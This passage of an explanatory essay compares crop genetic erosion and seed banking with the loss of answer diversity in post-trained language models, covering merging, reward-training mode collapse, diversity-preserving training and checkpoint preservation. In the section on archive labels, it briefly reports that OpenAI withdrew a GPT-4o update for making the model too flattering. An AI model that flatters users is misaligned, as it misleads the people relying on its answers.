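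Wang and colleagues then tested BACo on instructions, dialogue and creative writing, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. Their best router beat the strongest existing methods that need no training by 21.3% on a joint score of diversity and quality, and human ratings supported the result. The joint score doesn't measure how much of the base model's variety BACo keeps. BACo requires running two models instead of one.

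### Blending everything or selecting one gene

None of these methods lets a researcher select a single behavior the way a breeder selects a gene. If a researcher averages a base model equally with its tuned version, then averages the result with the tuned model five more times, the base model's share falls to (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. That is the same as the share of donor DNA in the unlinked genome after five backcrosses. But the plant has intact wild genes at a few loci and none at the others, while every weight in the merged model is 1.6% base model. Breeders can select among plants because each has kept different wild genes. Averaging produces only one model for each value of s, so a researcher can choose only s.

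The loss of instruction following at s = 0.4 therefore resembles linkage drag in its effect but not in its cause. Haggard and colleagues could look for plants in which recombination had separated resistance from some of the harm, but averaging has no equivalent of recombination. Hu and colleagues suggest giving each layer its own mixing share, which would produce many different merges to select from, though each layer would still affect many behaviors. BACo's router is more selective because it can use the base model only where the text could continue in several ways. But it selects places in the text rather than kinds of answer, so it cannot bring back sad endings and leave everything else unchanged.

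A successful merge also does not show that the tuned model still had the missing variety, because the base model may have supplied it. The formula for averaging can be rewritten as a correction to the tuned model:

θ_merged = θ_tuned + (1 − s) · (θ_base − θ_tuned)

This correction has as many numbers as the model has weights, so as a program it is far too long to be evidence that the alternatives were easy to reach in the tuned model. Merging shows that the base model had variety and that some of it can be combined with the tuned model's skills.

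BACo provides slightly more evidence about the tuned model. If the base model writes "Maine" and the tuned model continues with good advice about the coast, the tuned model retains information about Maine and may only have stopped suggesting it. Because the base model supplied the name, however, this evidence is no stronger than a good answer to a prompt that mentions Maine.

Evidence from introgression has the same limitation. Gur and Zamir's hybrids prove that *S. pennellii* has alleles that can raise tomato yields, but not that domestication removed them from the crop. *S. pennellii* is a relative of the cultivated tomato rather than its direct ancestor, so the crop may never have had those alleles. A base model is the tuned model's direct ancestor, so it is easier to tell what the tuned model started with. But to find out what is left, researchers still have to test the tuned model itself,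 just as Labate and Robertson had to look for wild alleles in cultivated tomatoes.

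## Farmers' landraces and training for several answers: keeping variety in use

Crossing and merging bring variety back once it has become rare. Farmers who save their own seed can prevent much of the loss by sowing and eating their landraces every year. Several research groups have tried something similar with language models, changing post-training so that a model keeps giving more than one good answer.

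### Fifty years of maize in Morelos

A farmer who saves seed chooses part of each harvest to sow the next season. Mastretta-Yanes, Tobin and colleagues (2024), in *Human management of ongoing evolutionary processes in agroecosystems*, describe two kinds of selection that act together. The farmer picks seed with the qualities they want, and plants that cope badly with the local soil, drought or insects leave little good seed to pick from. Because millions of farmers choose separately, a very large number of plants contribute to the next generation, and genetic drift stays weak. Commercial varieties come from far fewer plants, which breeders select at research stations under good growing conditions.

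Stored seed keeps the alleles it had when someone collected it, but it can't adapt to new pests or changing tastes in food. McLean-Rodríguez, Costich and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces compared across 50 years*, measured how genetically different stored and farmed maize had become. In 1967, 66 families in the Mexican state of Morelos gave 93 samples of maize to a gene bank. Fifty years later, only 12 of those families still grew landraces. The researchers collected 13 samples from them and compared each with its stored counterpart. Ten came from the same line of seed that the family had donated, and three came from newer seed of the same landrace that the family had switched to.

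The table shows what they found in ten seedlings per sample, at 74,739 DNA positions.

| | Stored since 1967 | Grown on farms |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that vary | 61,789 | 59,510 |
| Expected heterozygosity | 0.0781 | 0.0770 |
| Positions with an allele found only in this group | 15,229 | 12,950 |
| Of these, alleles with a frequency above 5% | 73 | 83 |

The farm samples had lost variation at about 3% of the positions examined, but heterozygosity had hardly changed. Nearly all the alleles found in only one group were rare, and many probably exist in both groups, because an allele with a frequency of 0.5% is missing from a sample of 130 seedlings about 27% of the time.

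However, the farmed maize had changed more than chance would explain at eight places in the genome. Farmers said they chose large, full ears. For *Ancho*, a landrace used in the hominy soup pozole, they also wanted wide white kernels, and demand from buyers had strengthened that preference since the 1970s. Several of the eight places lie near DNA that other studies had linked to kernel width. The families had therefore kept adapting their maize to its use while losing little variety elsewhere in the genome.

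Most of the risk comes from the 54 families who no longer grew landraces. The 13 original samples contained about 83% of the alleles in the whole 1967 collection, so the remaining 17% now depend on other farms and the gene bank. Morelos may be an extreme case. *Transcriptional differentiation of UV‐B protectant genes in maize landraces* cites a survey of 2,073 households in Chiapas, where between 60% and 100% of small-scale farmers planted traditional maize.

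Families have good reasons to stop growing varied maize. Genetically varied populations usually yield little, according to *Long‐term on‐farm participatory maize breeding by stratified mass selection retains molecular diversity*, so a family that keeps one may harvest less than it could. A better price can make up for the smaller harvest. Six of the eight *Ancho* samples from Morelos came from families who also sold their crop, but the five samples outside this group of eight came from families who kept all of theirs. Breeders everywhere benefit from the variety that these households maintain, and Mastretta-Yanes and colleagues argue that public policy should support the households' livelihoods and reduce their risks. Better selection can also reduce the loss from growing varied maize. In a long-running Portuguese program, selection on farms preserved the diversity of two maize populations,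 though it improved the performance of only one.

### Why reward training settles on one answer

A model's alternatives also need something that keeps them in use, and the standard training objective does not supply it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show this by comparing two answers, a and b, under the reweighting formula:

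log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_base(a)/π_base(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/λ

Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. With λ = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, or more than 10⁴³ times. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same as in the base model at any λ, so an answer that was 15 times as common as another is still 15 times as common.

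When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, a single value of λ makes them equally likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Raising λ above that value makes the common answer more likely than the rare one, and lowering it does the reverse. A third answer would generally need a different λ, so tuning the penalty cannot make a whole range of answers equally likely.

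The formula describes where training would end up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it gets there when reward is the only goal. In their simplified model, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_a/p_b) = p_a · A_a − p_b · A_b

where A is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose that a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.6 and A is 0.4 for both correct answers. The rate is then 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so the more common answer pulls further ahead even though both are equally good. The pull weakens as the wrong answer disappears and A shrinks. Real training may also stop long before one answer takes over, as with Olmo 3's RL-Zero models,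 which kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

To keep several answers, the objective has to pay more for a good answer when it is rare. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by changing the reward of every answer above a quality threshold:

r̄(y) = r(z) + λ · (log π_base(z) − log π_base(y))

Here z is a good answer that the base model gives often. If y is 15 times rarer than z and λ is 0.1, y gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 15, or 0.27, which is just enough to cancel its disadvantage. The ideal result therefore gives all good answers the same probability. But this applies to individual texts, so if happy endings can be worded in more ways than sad ones, happy endings as a group still get a larger share.

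Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. In their simplified model, this creates a stable balance where each answer's share is proportional to its reward, so the two correct answers get half each. The method needs a way to tell whether two texts count as the same answer, which is easy for numbers but hard for stories. It also can't reward an answer that doesn't appear in the batch.

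### Setting target shares for perspectives

Dierking and colleagues, whose one-sided training made models hard to steer, propose a method that lets the developer decide how often each perspective should appear. They call it stance-distribution matching. The developer sets a target q, such as 70% of answers from one perspective and 30% from another, and training maximizes

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base) − μ · KL(p ‖ q)

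The first two terms are the standard objective. In the third, p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, and μ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the target.

To find the best shares, let p_RL be the shares that ordinary reward training would produce. Moving away from them lowers the standard objective by at least λ · KL(p ‖ p_RL). Training therefore has to minimize

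λ · KL(p ‖ p_RL) + μ · KL(p ‖ q)

and the solution for each perspective s is

p*(s) ∝ p_RL(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = μ/(λ + μ)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the reward-trained shares and the target.

Suppose a model is asked whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. After reward training, 99% of its answers favor planning and 1% favor an open itinerary, while the target is 70% and 30%. If μ equals λ, α is one half, and the new shares are proportional to √(0.99 × 0.70) = 0.832 and √(0.01 × 0.30) = 0.055. Dividing by their sum gives 93.8% and 6.2%. An ordinary average would give the open itinerary 15.5%. The geometric mean stays closer to the smaller number, so the developer needs a heavy penalty to get near the target.

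| Target penalty μ | α | Share for an open itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reward training) | 0 | 1% |
| Equal to λ | 0.5 | 6.2% |
| 3 times λ | 0.75 | 14.4% |
| 9 times λ | 0.9 | 22.8% |
| Target met exactly | 1 | 30% |

Dierking and colleagues also prove that if μ stays fixed, a perspective with a positive target never vanishes as λ approaches zero, though it can become very rare. For example, with a target of 30%, a best reward that is lower by 1, and μ = 0.2, its share falls toward 0.29%, the same share as the sad endings in the earlier example.

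The method does not change the proportions of the reward-trained answers within each perspective. If reward training has left only one common argument for an open itinerary, users will see that argument more often, but other arguments for it will remain rare.

One language model selects the prompts that involve the chosen values, and another rates where each answer falls between the two sides. The ratings for all relevant prompts go into one pool, because measuring the shares for each prompt separately would take too many samples. The trained model could therefore meet an even target by always recommending a plan for trips and flexibility for careers. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural because they care about the mix of views across a model's use. But someone who asks only about trips would never see an answer that favors flexibility.

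Their preliminary test covered two settings with one model of 8 billion weights. In each, a reward pushed the model toward one side of one cultural dimension, while the target applied to a different one. The model moved to the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. They did not establish whether the method also preserves steerability. *MaD-RL* (2026) takes a related approach for cases where a program can count the answers and compare their frequencies with a known target.

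### Tags, numbered roles and human examples

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that larger models lost more variety in post-training than smaller ones. It tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labeled features such as the location, the genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Requesting several stories in one reply narrowed the gap between base and tuned models but didn't close it. In Llama, it also stopped variety from declining with size. The paper suggests that larger models lose more variety because they fit the narrow SFT examples more closely.

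The paper's remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing. During pretraining, short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" come before each passage. During SFT, each example answer also has tags, but training almost never corrects the model's predictions of them, so the model learns to write a better answer about a given subject without learning which subjects the examples favor. In use, the finished model first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

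The researchers tested this by pretraining models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion weights. They scored variety by entropy, which rises as the labels become more numerous and more evenly spread. At the largest size, ordinary SFT lowered the ordinary base model's score from 8.56 to 6.88, while the model with tags scored 8.30, avoiding about 85% of the loss. It was about as accurate on school math as the ordinary model (36.4% and 35.4%). When it answered without writing tags first, its entropy dropped to 7.01, so the same weights can produce narrow or varied stories with no hint from the user. But adding tags only at the SFT stage helped little, so the method can't fix a model already pretrained without them.

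*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make one model answer differently under numbered roles. An instruction such as "You are role 3" comes before the user's request. In training, six roles answer each prompt, and a reward model scores the answers for quality. An answer also earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if its score passes a threshold based on how well the original model did on that prompt. Without a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

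The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which is already an assistant, on 10,000 prompts. The average embedding distance between its answers to open-ended requests, measured with written reasoning turned off, rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests, without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The table shows three other tests, which have their own quality scales.

| Test | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
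|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (creative and open questions) | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience (ideas for new papers) | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The threshold does not always protect quality. With written reasoning turned on, diversity on NoveltyBench tripled to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The bonus also rewards answers only for being different. When the researchers asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, including *The Night Circus* and *The Midnight Library*. The reward does not tie the answers to the base model's range or to how common each answer should be.

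Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, aim for the right amount of variety, which can mean less of it. They measure how often two answers to the same question match, and divide the model's rate by the rate among people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and below 1 too much. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so its ratio is 1.58.

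They applied SFT to four assistants with about 2 to 4 billion weights, using real answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The fourth model started close to the human level, but training on a small dataset pushed its ratio on one survey up to 2.22 before more data brought it back down. On programming problems, two models started with more varied solutions than people's and two with less varied ones, and training moved all four toward the human level. Unlike Olmo 3 Think, which lost most of its variety in SFT, these models imitated thousands of people rather than two other models.

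A model can have a ratio of 1 even when its answers don't match people's, for example if it splits 40 to 60 where people split 60 to 40. Like heterozygosity, the ratio changes little when a rare view disappears.

### Who sets the target

Each of these methods depends on someone's judgment about which differences matter. In stance-distribution matching, the developer directly sets the share of each stance. Tags preserve variety only in the features someone chose to tag, and the numbered roles depend on how a reward model scores quality. Even with survey data, which look more neutral, someone has to choose the population, and the World Values Survey would give different targets for different countries. The base model's shares are no better as a standard, because they reflect how often people write something, which may have little to do with how many people believe it or how good it is.

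In Morelos, each family chose its own maize seed without a statewide target, and the variety came from the differences among their choices. A developer who sets one target for all users is more like a breeder at a research station. Letting users or communities set their own targets would be closer to the farmers' practice, but it works only if the model can still follow those targets.

Dierking and colleagues limit the target to perspectives from which someone could reasonably answer the prompt. This excludes a wrong date of birth and includes both ways of planning a trip. Harder cases depend on what counts as reasonable, and frequency is a poor guide to that, since a common belief can be false and a rare one sensible. They leave open how developers should choose each perspective's share.

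There is also a good case for a narrow default, because most people who ask for advice read only one answer. If the model drew its perspective at random, two people with the same problem would get different advice for no reason that either could see. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a fallback when the model has no information about the user, provided the user can override it. For example, a model may suggest a recipe with meat as long as it switches when told that the user is vegan. Their retraining on recognition restored steerability while most defaults stayed narrow.

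The weakness of this arrangement is that people cannot request a view they have never heard of. A default that reaches millions of users also makes one reasonable view far more visible than the others. For contested questions, a single answer that sets out several views avoids this problem without leaving the advice to chance. Separate answers are more useful to someone who will compare them, such as a writer looking for an ending or a scientist looking for a hypothesis. Numbered roles work well for both cases because the user can turn them on when a range of answers is useful and leave them off otherwise.

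Target shares and tags can protect only the alternatives that someone has named. Training on human examples can also preserve unnamed alternatives, but only if they appear in the sample. The rest can become rarer with each round of training, even if they might later prove useful.

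## Seed banks and saved checkpoints: storing what is no longer in use

Storage can protect alternatives that nobody has identified or chosen for training, because a curator can keep seeds and a developer can keep model weights without knowing what in them may be useful. Crop scientists have been storing seed for about a century. During that time, they have needed some of the seed they stored and have lost some of it.

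### A wheat collection from the 1920s and 1930s

Arthur Watkins, of the School of Agriculture in Cambridge, was interested in where crops came from. In the 1920s and 1930s he used contacts at the London Board of Trade to buy wheat landraces, many from local markets. He gathered more than 7,000 samples of bread and macaroni wheat, according to Wingen, Orford and colleagues (2014) in *Establishing the A. E. Watkins landrace cultivar collection as a resource*. Many samples died in storage during the Second World War, but about 826 bread wheats from 32 countries are still alive.

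The surviving collection covers some countries much better than others. In *High‐density genotyping of the A.E. Watkins Collection of hexaploid landraces*, Winfield, Allen and colleagues (2017) examined 804 accessions. Of these, 128 came from India and 99 from Spain, but only four from Syria and two from Ethiopia.

Winfield and colleagues also found that the choice of DNA markers can hide what a collection contains. They first compared the landraces with modern varieties using about 35,000 markers made for breeders. Of the markers that varied, only 1% varied in the landraces but not in the modern varieties. They then used about 820,000 markers on 120 of the landraces and 145 modern varieties, and 32% of the markers that varied in the landraces did not vary in the modern wheat. The breeders' set probably consisted mostly of markers already known to vary in modern wheat, so it could detect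 little of the variation that modern wheat lacked. A test of a language model has the same weakness if researchers take their list of possible answers from the assistant's output.

Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing landrace diversity empowers wheat breeding*, avoided this problem by sequencing the whole genomes of 827 Watkins accessions and 208 modern varieties. They sorted the landraces into seven ancestral groups and found that modern wheat descends from only two, from Western and Central Europe. They could piece together more than half of the modern genomes from stretches of DNA matching just 26 accessions. About 62% of the single-letter DNA differences they found occurred only in the landraces, though that share is high partly because they sequenced about four times as many landraces as modern varieties.

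The number of groups is less certain than the narrow origin of modern wheat. Wingen and colleagues found nine groups using 41 markers, while Winfield and colleagues found three using the breeders' set of markers. But they also found that European landraces were closest to modern European varieties.

The collection has already supplied useful genes. Warrior, an aggressive strain of the fungal disease yellow rust, appeared long after Watkins had stopped collecting. Only 33 of the 827 accessions resist it, 14 of them from Iran. Cheng and colleagues could not find the genes responsible by comparing all the accessions, because too few carried them. They then crossed individual landraces with Paragon, a British spring wheat, since about half of the inbred lines from such a cross carry any given landrace allele. This way they found 15 new places in the genome that give resistance to yellow rust,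 12 of them from accessions outside the two groups behind modern wheat. Another gene, *Pm4f*, protects against a strain of wheat blast found in Bangladesh and Zambia. Researchers have detected the resistant allele only in Watkins landraces, and breeders in several parts of the world are now using it.

The evidence on yield is weaker. One landrace segment on chromosome 7B raised Paragon's yield by 0.39 tonnes per hectare. But Paragon dates from 1998 and yields only about 70% as much as modern British winter wheat, so the same segment may add less to the best varieties.

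### Grassy stunt virus and the 1970 maize blight

In the 1970s, grassy stunt virus damaged rice across much of Asia. Scientists at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines tested more than 6,000 accessions and found good resistance in just one, a sample of the wild rice *Oryza nivara* from India. They crossed the resistance into cultivated rice and released the first resistant varieties in 1974. If the institute had kept only a random half of its accessions, it would have had an even chance of discarding the resistant one.

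The US maize blight of 1970 involved DNA outside the cell nucleus. The surrounding cytoplasm contains mitochondria, which have a little DNA and pass only from the seed parent to its offspring. Seed companies liked a type called Texas cytoplasm because it stops a plant from making pollen, so they could produce hybrid seed without removing the pollen-bearing tassels from millions of plants. By 1970, about 85% of US maize had this cytoplasm. A new strain of a leaf fungus made a toxin that attacked its mitochondria, and the country lost about 15% of its crop.

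Seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm, and to removing tassels, within a few seasons. They could switch quickly because breeders had kept growing a normal version of each line to pollinate the plants with Texas cytoplasm, which make no pollen. This made normal cytoplasm far easier to bring back than one wild plant among thousands of stored samples.

The blight also shows that a crop can look varied and still share one weakness. The hybrids differed in their nuclear genes, which most measures of diversity cover, but nearly all had the same kind of mitochondria. Similarly, a dozen assistants from different companies may look diverse even if most learned from the same teacher model.

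### How seed banks lose variety

Seed banks around the world hold roughly six million catalogued samples. Curators test whether the stored seeds still germinate, and they grow a new generation when too many have died or breeders have used up the supply.

Each time a seed bank regrows a sample, it can lose more rare alleles. Wheat mostly fertilizes itself, so the two copies of a gene in one plant are usually identical, and 20 plants carry only about 20 independent copies. An allele at 5% frequency has about a 36% chance of being lost in one round with 20 plants, and roughly 70% over five rounds. Growing more plants and taking equal amounts of seed from each slows the loss.

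Regrowing seed also unintentionally selects for plants that suit the seed bank's fields. Suppose half the plants in an accession flower early and half late, and the late ones leave 20% fewer seeds at this site. After ten rounds of regrowing, the ratio of late to early plants falls from 1 to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so the late plants' share drops from 50% to about 10%.

Many landraces are mixtures of this kind. Wingen and colleagues sowed four seeds from each accession and found strikingly different plants in 28% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because a type that makes up 10% of an accession would be missing from a sample of four seeds about 66% of the time. They then bred one uniform line from each accession, or two if the plants had differed, by growing a single seed in each of six generations. Uniform lines let researchers repeat an experiment on nearly identical plants, but each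 line contains only the genetic variation in its first seed. A seed bank that kept the lines and discarded the original mixture would lose the rest of the variation.

An accession can also sit unused for decades because nobody knows what traits it has. Cheng and colleagues name missing genetic and field data as one reason breeders rarely use landraces. Filling that gap for the Watkins collection took more than 717,000 observations over ten years.

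### From Aleppo to Svalbard and back

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 141,000 seed samples near Aleppo, Syria. Between 2008 and 2014, it sent duplicates of 116,476 of them to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. War then cut off the Syrian site. The seeds there were still safely stored, but staff could no longer regrow them or supply them to breeders. In 2015, ICARDA became the first institution to ask for seeds back from Svalbard.

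The first 38,073 accessions went to Lebanon and Morocco, where staff sowed them that November. Another 54,354 followed in 2017. By September 2017, ICARDA had returned fresh seed of more than 20,000 accessions to the vault, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017). The last 24,049 accessions left Svalbard in 2019. By then ICARDA had regrown and returned 42,729 accessions, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*.

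ICARDA lost only 1,657 accessions in the war, about 1.2% of its Syrian collection, according to Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard*. Svalbard held about 80% of the collection, so other seed banks presumably had copies of most of the rest.

A second copy helps most when someone replaces a lost one quickly. Suppose a site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year. A single copy then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of surviving 50 years. With copies at two sites, and a replacement within the year whenever one fails, the seeds disappear only if both sites fail in the same year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of survival rises to 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%. This is why ICARDA's return of fresh seed to the vault matters. Independence matters too, because two copies in Aleppo would have faced the same war.

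### Which models developers keep

Unlike seeds, a stored model does not need to be regrown, but its owner can delete it. Models whose weights anyone can download are the most secure, because no single company can delete every copy. Olmo 3's release is unusually complete, with its base model and checkpoints from every stage of training. Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which other researchers used in the experiments on reasoning and merging, also have public base models. Fewer developers publish checkpoints from within a training stage. Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is an early example, with 154 checkpoints per model.

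If a model's weights are unpublished, their preservation depends on the company that holds them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and the interests of users who value a particular one. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic adds an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete the weights, and says it intends to find a way to preserve them even if the company closes.

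The promise does not mention base models or training checkpoints, and it would not cover a base model that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much in-house. If post-training has erased an alternative behavior, storing only the finished assistant does not save it, just as a seed bank that stored modern wheat but no landraces would not save the traits modern wheat has lost.

OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it does not commit in its retirement policy to keeping the weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and davinci-002, two of the company's few public base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. Their training data ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they were also among the last such models trained on web text with few chatbot answers.

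### Stored weights that nobody can use

A model can be safely stored but inaccessible, like the seeds in Aleppo. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, although the company keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and developers can apply for access, but the company does not promise the same for other models.

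Retirement also prevents outsiders from repeating experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with probabilities. That model stopped accepting requests on Anthropic's own platforms on June 15, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Dierking and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini to favor one side of a cultural question. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini and its fine-tuned copies on January 14, 2027. The experiments Dierking's team ran on Llama-3.1 will remain repeatable because anyone can keep that model's weights.

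Companies can also narrow access to a model that is still running. Anthropic's newest programming interface no longer lets developers set the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens, and Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Outsiders can still test prompts such as verbalized sampling, but they can't check how much of the sameness in a model's output comes from its sampling settings. The relearning test requires fine-tuning, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on January 6, 2027.

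The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day. It had restored the model once before, after some paying users asked for more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models (OpenAI, 2026). *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that users had been campaigning to keep the model since 2025 and were still doing so eight months after its retirement. Campaigners say the 0.1% figure was low partly because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 by default and free users could not choose GPT-4o. In July 2026, a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the weights or at least promise not to delete them, but it had received no reply by October.

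Even a fair count would measure only present demand. In the Watkins collection, 4% of the wheat accessions resist the Warrior strain, but there was no demand for that resistance before the strain appeared.

### Solving problems with earlier checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints from a training run can have practical value too. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints while training a Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, using the RLVR method GRPO. They compared the checkpoints by their most likely answers to test questions. At least one checkpoint was right and the final model wrong on 15.8% of the questions in MATH-500 and 40.9% of those in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

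The second figure is weak evidence of forgetting because GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, with four options per question. If eight checkpoints all guessed at random, the last would be wrong on 75% of the questions and at least one of the other seven would be right on 87%, so about 65% of the questions would look forgotten. Lucky guesses are much rarer on MATH-500, where the model has to produce the answer. Even there, a small change in the weights can switch a model from one likely answer to another without removing either.

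Li and colleagues therefore also compared two ways of drawing 64 answers. One took all 64 from the final model, and the other took eight from each checkpoint. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability rⱼ and supplies kⱼ answers, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − r₁)^k₁ · (1 − r₂)^k₂ · … · (1 − r₈)^k₈

Suppose one earlier checkpoint solves a problem 10% of the time, while the final model and six other earlier checkpoints each solve it 0.1% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the final model would produce at least one correct answer about 6% of the time, compared with about 59% for sampling eight answers from each of the eight checkpoints.

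The mixture's solve rate was over 19 percentage points higher than the final model's on AIME 2024, over 13 points higher on AMC and over 4 points higher on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the gains were about six problems on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025. Choosing the most common answer also worked better with the mixture, by at least seven points on each set. When Li and colleagues used three checkpoints instead of eight, voting still did better than with a mixture of the final model and two unrelated models. Older versions of a model can therefore be more useful than other models, at least when the others are weaker at mathematics.

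This result is a good reason to keep checkpoints, but it does not show that the final model had lost the solutions. The final model may still find some of them once in a thousand attempts, which 64 answers would usually miss. A solution from an earlier checkpoint shows only that the earlier checkpoint can produce it, just as finding a gene in a stored seed does not show whether the plants in a farmer's field still carry it.

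Eight full copies of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 112 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Li and colleagues reduced this storage with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each change as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a change of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sampling from eight LoRA checkpoints also beat the final model on AIME, though they trained the model by SFT in this test. LoRA has to be used from the start of training, so it can't shrink the checkpoints of a run that changed every weight freely.

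### Assistant text in base models

A wild plant near a field can receive crop pollen, so its seeds may carry crop genes. Collectors of wild seed therefore record where each plant grew. In maize, genes have moved mainly from the wild plant, teosinte, into the crop, but collectors can't assume that for every species.

Base models can pick up assistant behavior in a similar way. The Olmo 3 developers added assistant text late in pretraining. Other base models may learn the behavior from chatbot answers that people have posted online, even if their developers add no assistant text.

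Suppose, for example, the pretraining data contain 200 human answers to requests for a story, and 30% of them have sad endings. The developer adds 1,800 answers from an assistant whose stories end sadly 0.29% of the time. About 65 of the 2,000 stories, or 3.3%, then have sad endings. If the base model learns this frequency and post-training lowers it to 0.29%, sad endings are 11 times rarer than in the base model and about 100 times rarer than in the human answers.

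The effect probably depends on the prompt. A base model trained on many direct requests followed by assistant answers may respond to such requests like an assistant but still write varied stories when given the opening lines of a novel. Researchers can measure this with Olmo 3 by giving the same prompts to checkpoints from before and after the developers added the assistant text. The earlier checkpoint may be a better choice than the finished base model for a developer that wants to keep one reference copy.

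### What an archive should contain

Weights are useless without the tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbered tokens. The number 5,000 might stand for "farm" in one tokenizer and "ing" in another, so the wrong tokenizer would give the model nonsense as input. An archive also needs the code that arranges the weights into layers and runs them. An archived assistant needs its chat template and usual sampling settings too, since both affect how varied its answers are.

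Each saved copy needs an exact label. GPT-4o changed several times under one name, and OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The coalition's request therefore specifies the version from March 2025. According to 量子位, users noticed in September 2025 that ChatGPT was sending some emotional conversations to a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. Anyone who saved those replies as examples of GPT-4o would have mislabeled them.

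In a proposal of October 2026, one campaigner asks for GPT-4o's weights but not its training data or methods. With the weights, code and tokenizer, researchers could talk to the model, study its internal activity or retrain it. But to find out where an alternative came from, or to build the comparison model that the relearning test requires, they would also need records of the training data detailed enough to train a similar model without that alternative. Olmo 3's developers list the data for every step.

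Before retiring a model, a developer could save its answers to a fixed set of prompts, which would help people decide later which stored model to open. Each prompt would need 299 answers to give a 95% chance of including a kind of answer that the model gives 1% of the time. For 1,000 prompts and about three kilobytes per answer, the set would take up roughly 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Saved answers resemble pressed plants in a herbarium, which record what grew but can't grow again. They can show that an alternative once existed, even if nobody can run the model any more, but they can't show how the model would answer a new prompt.
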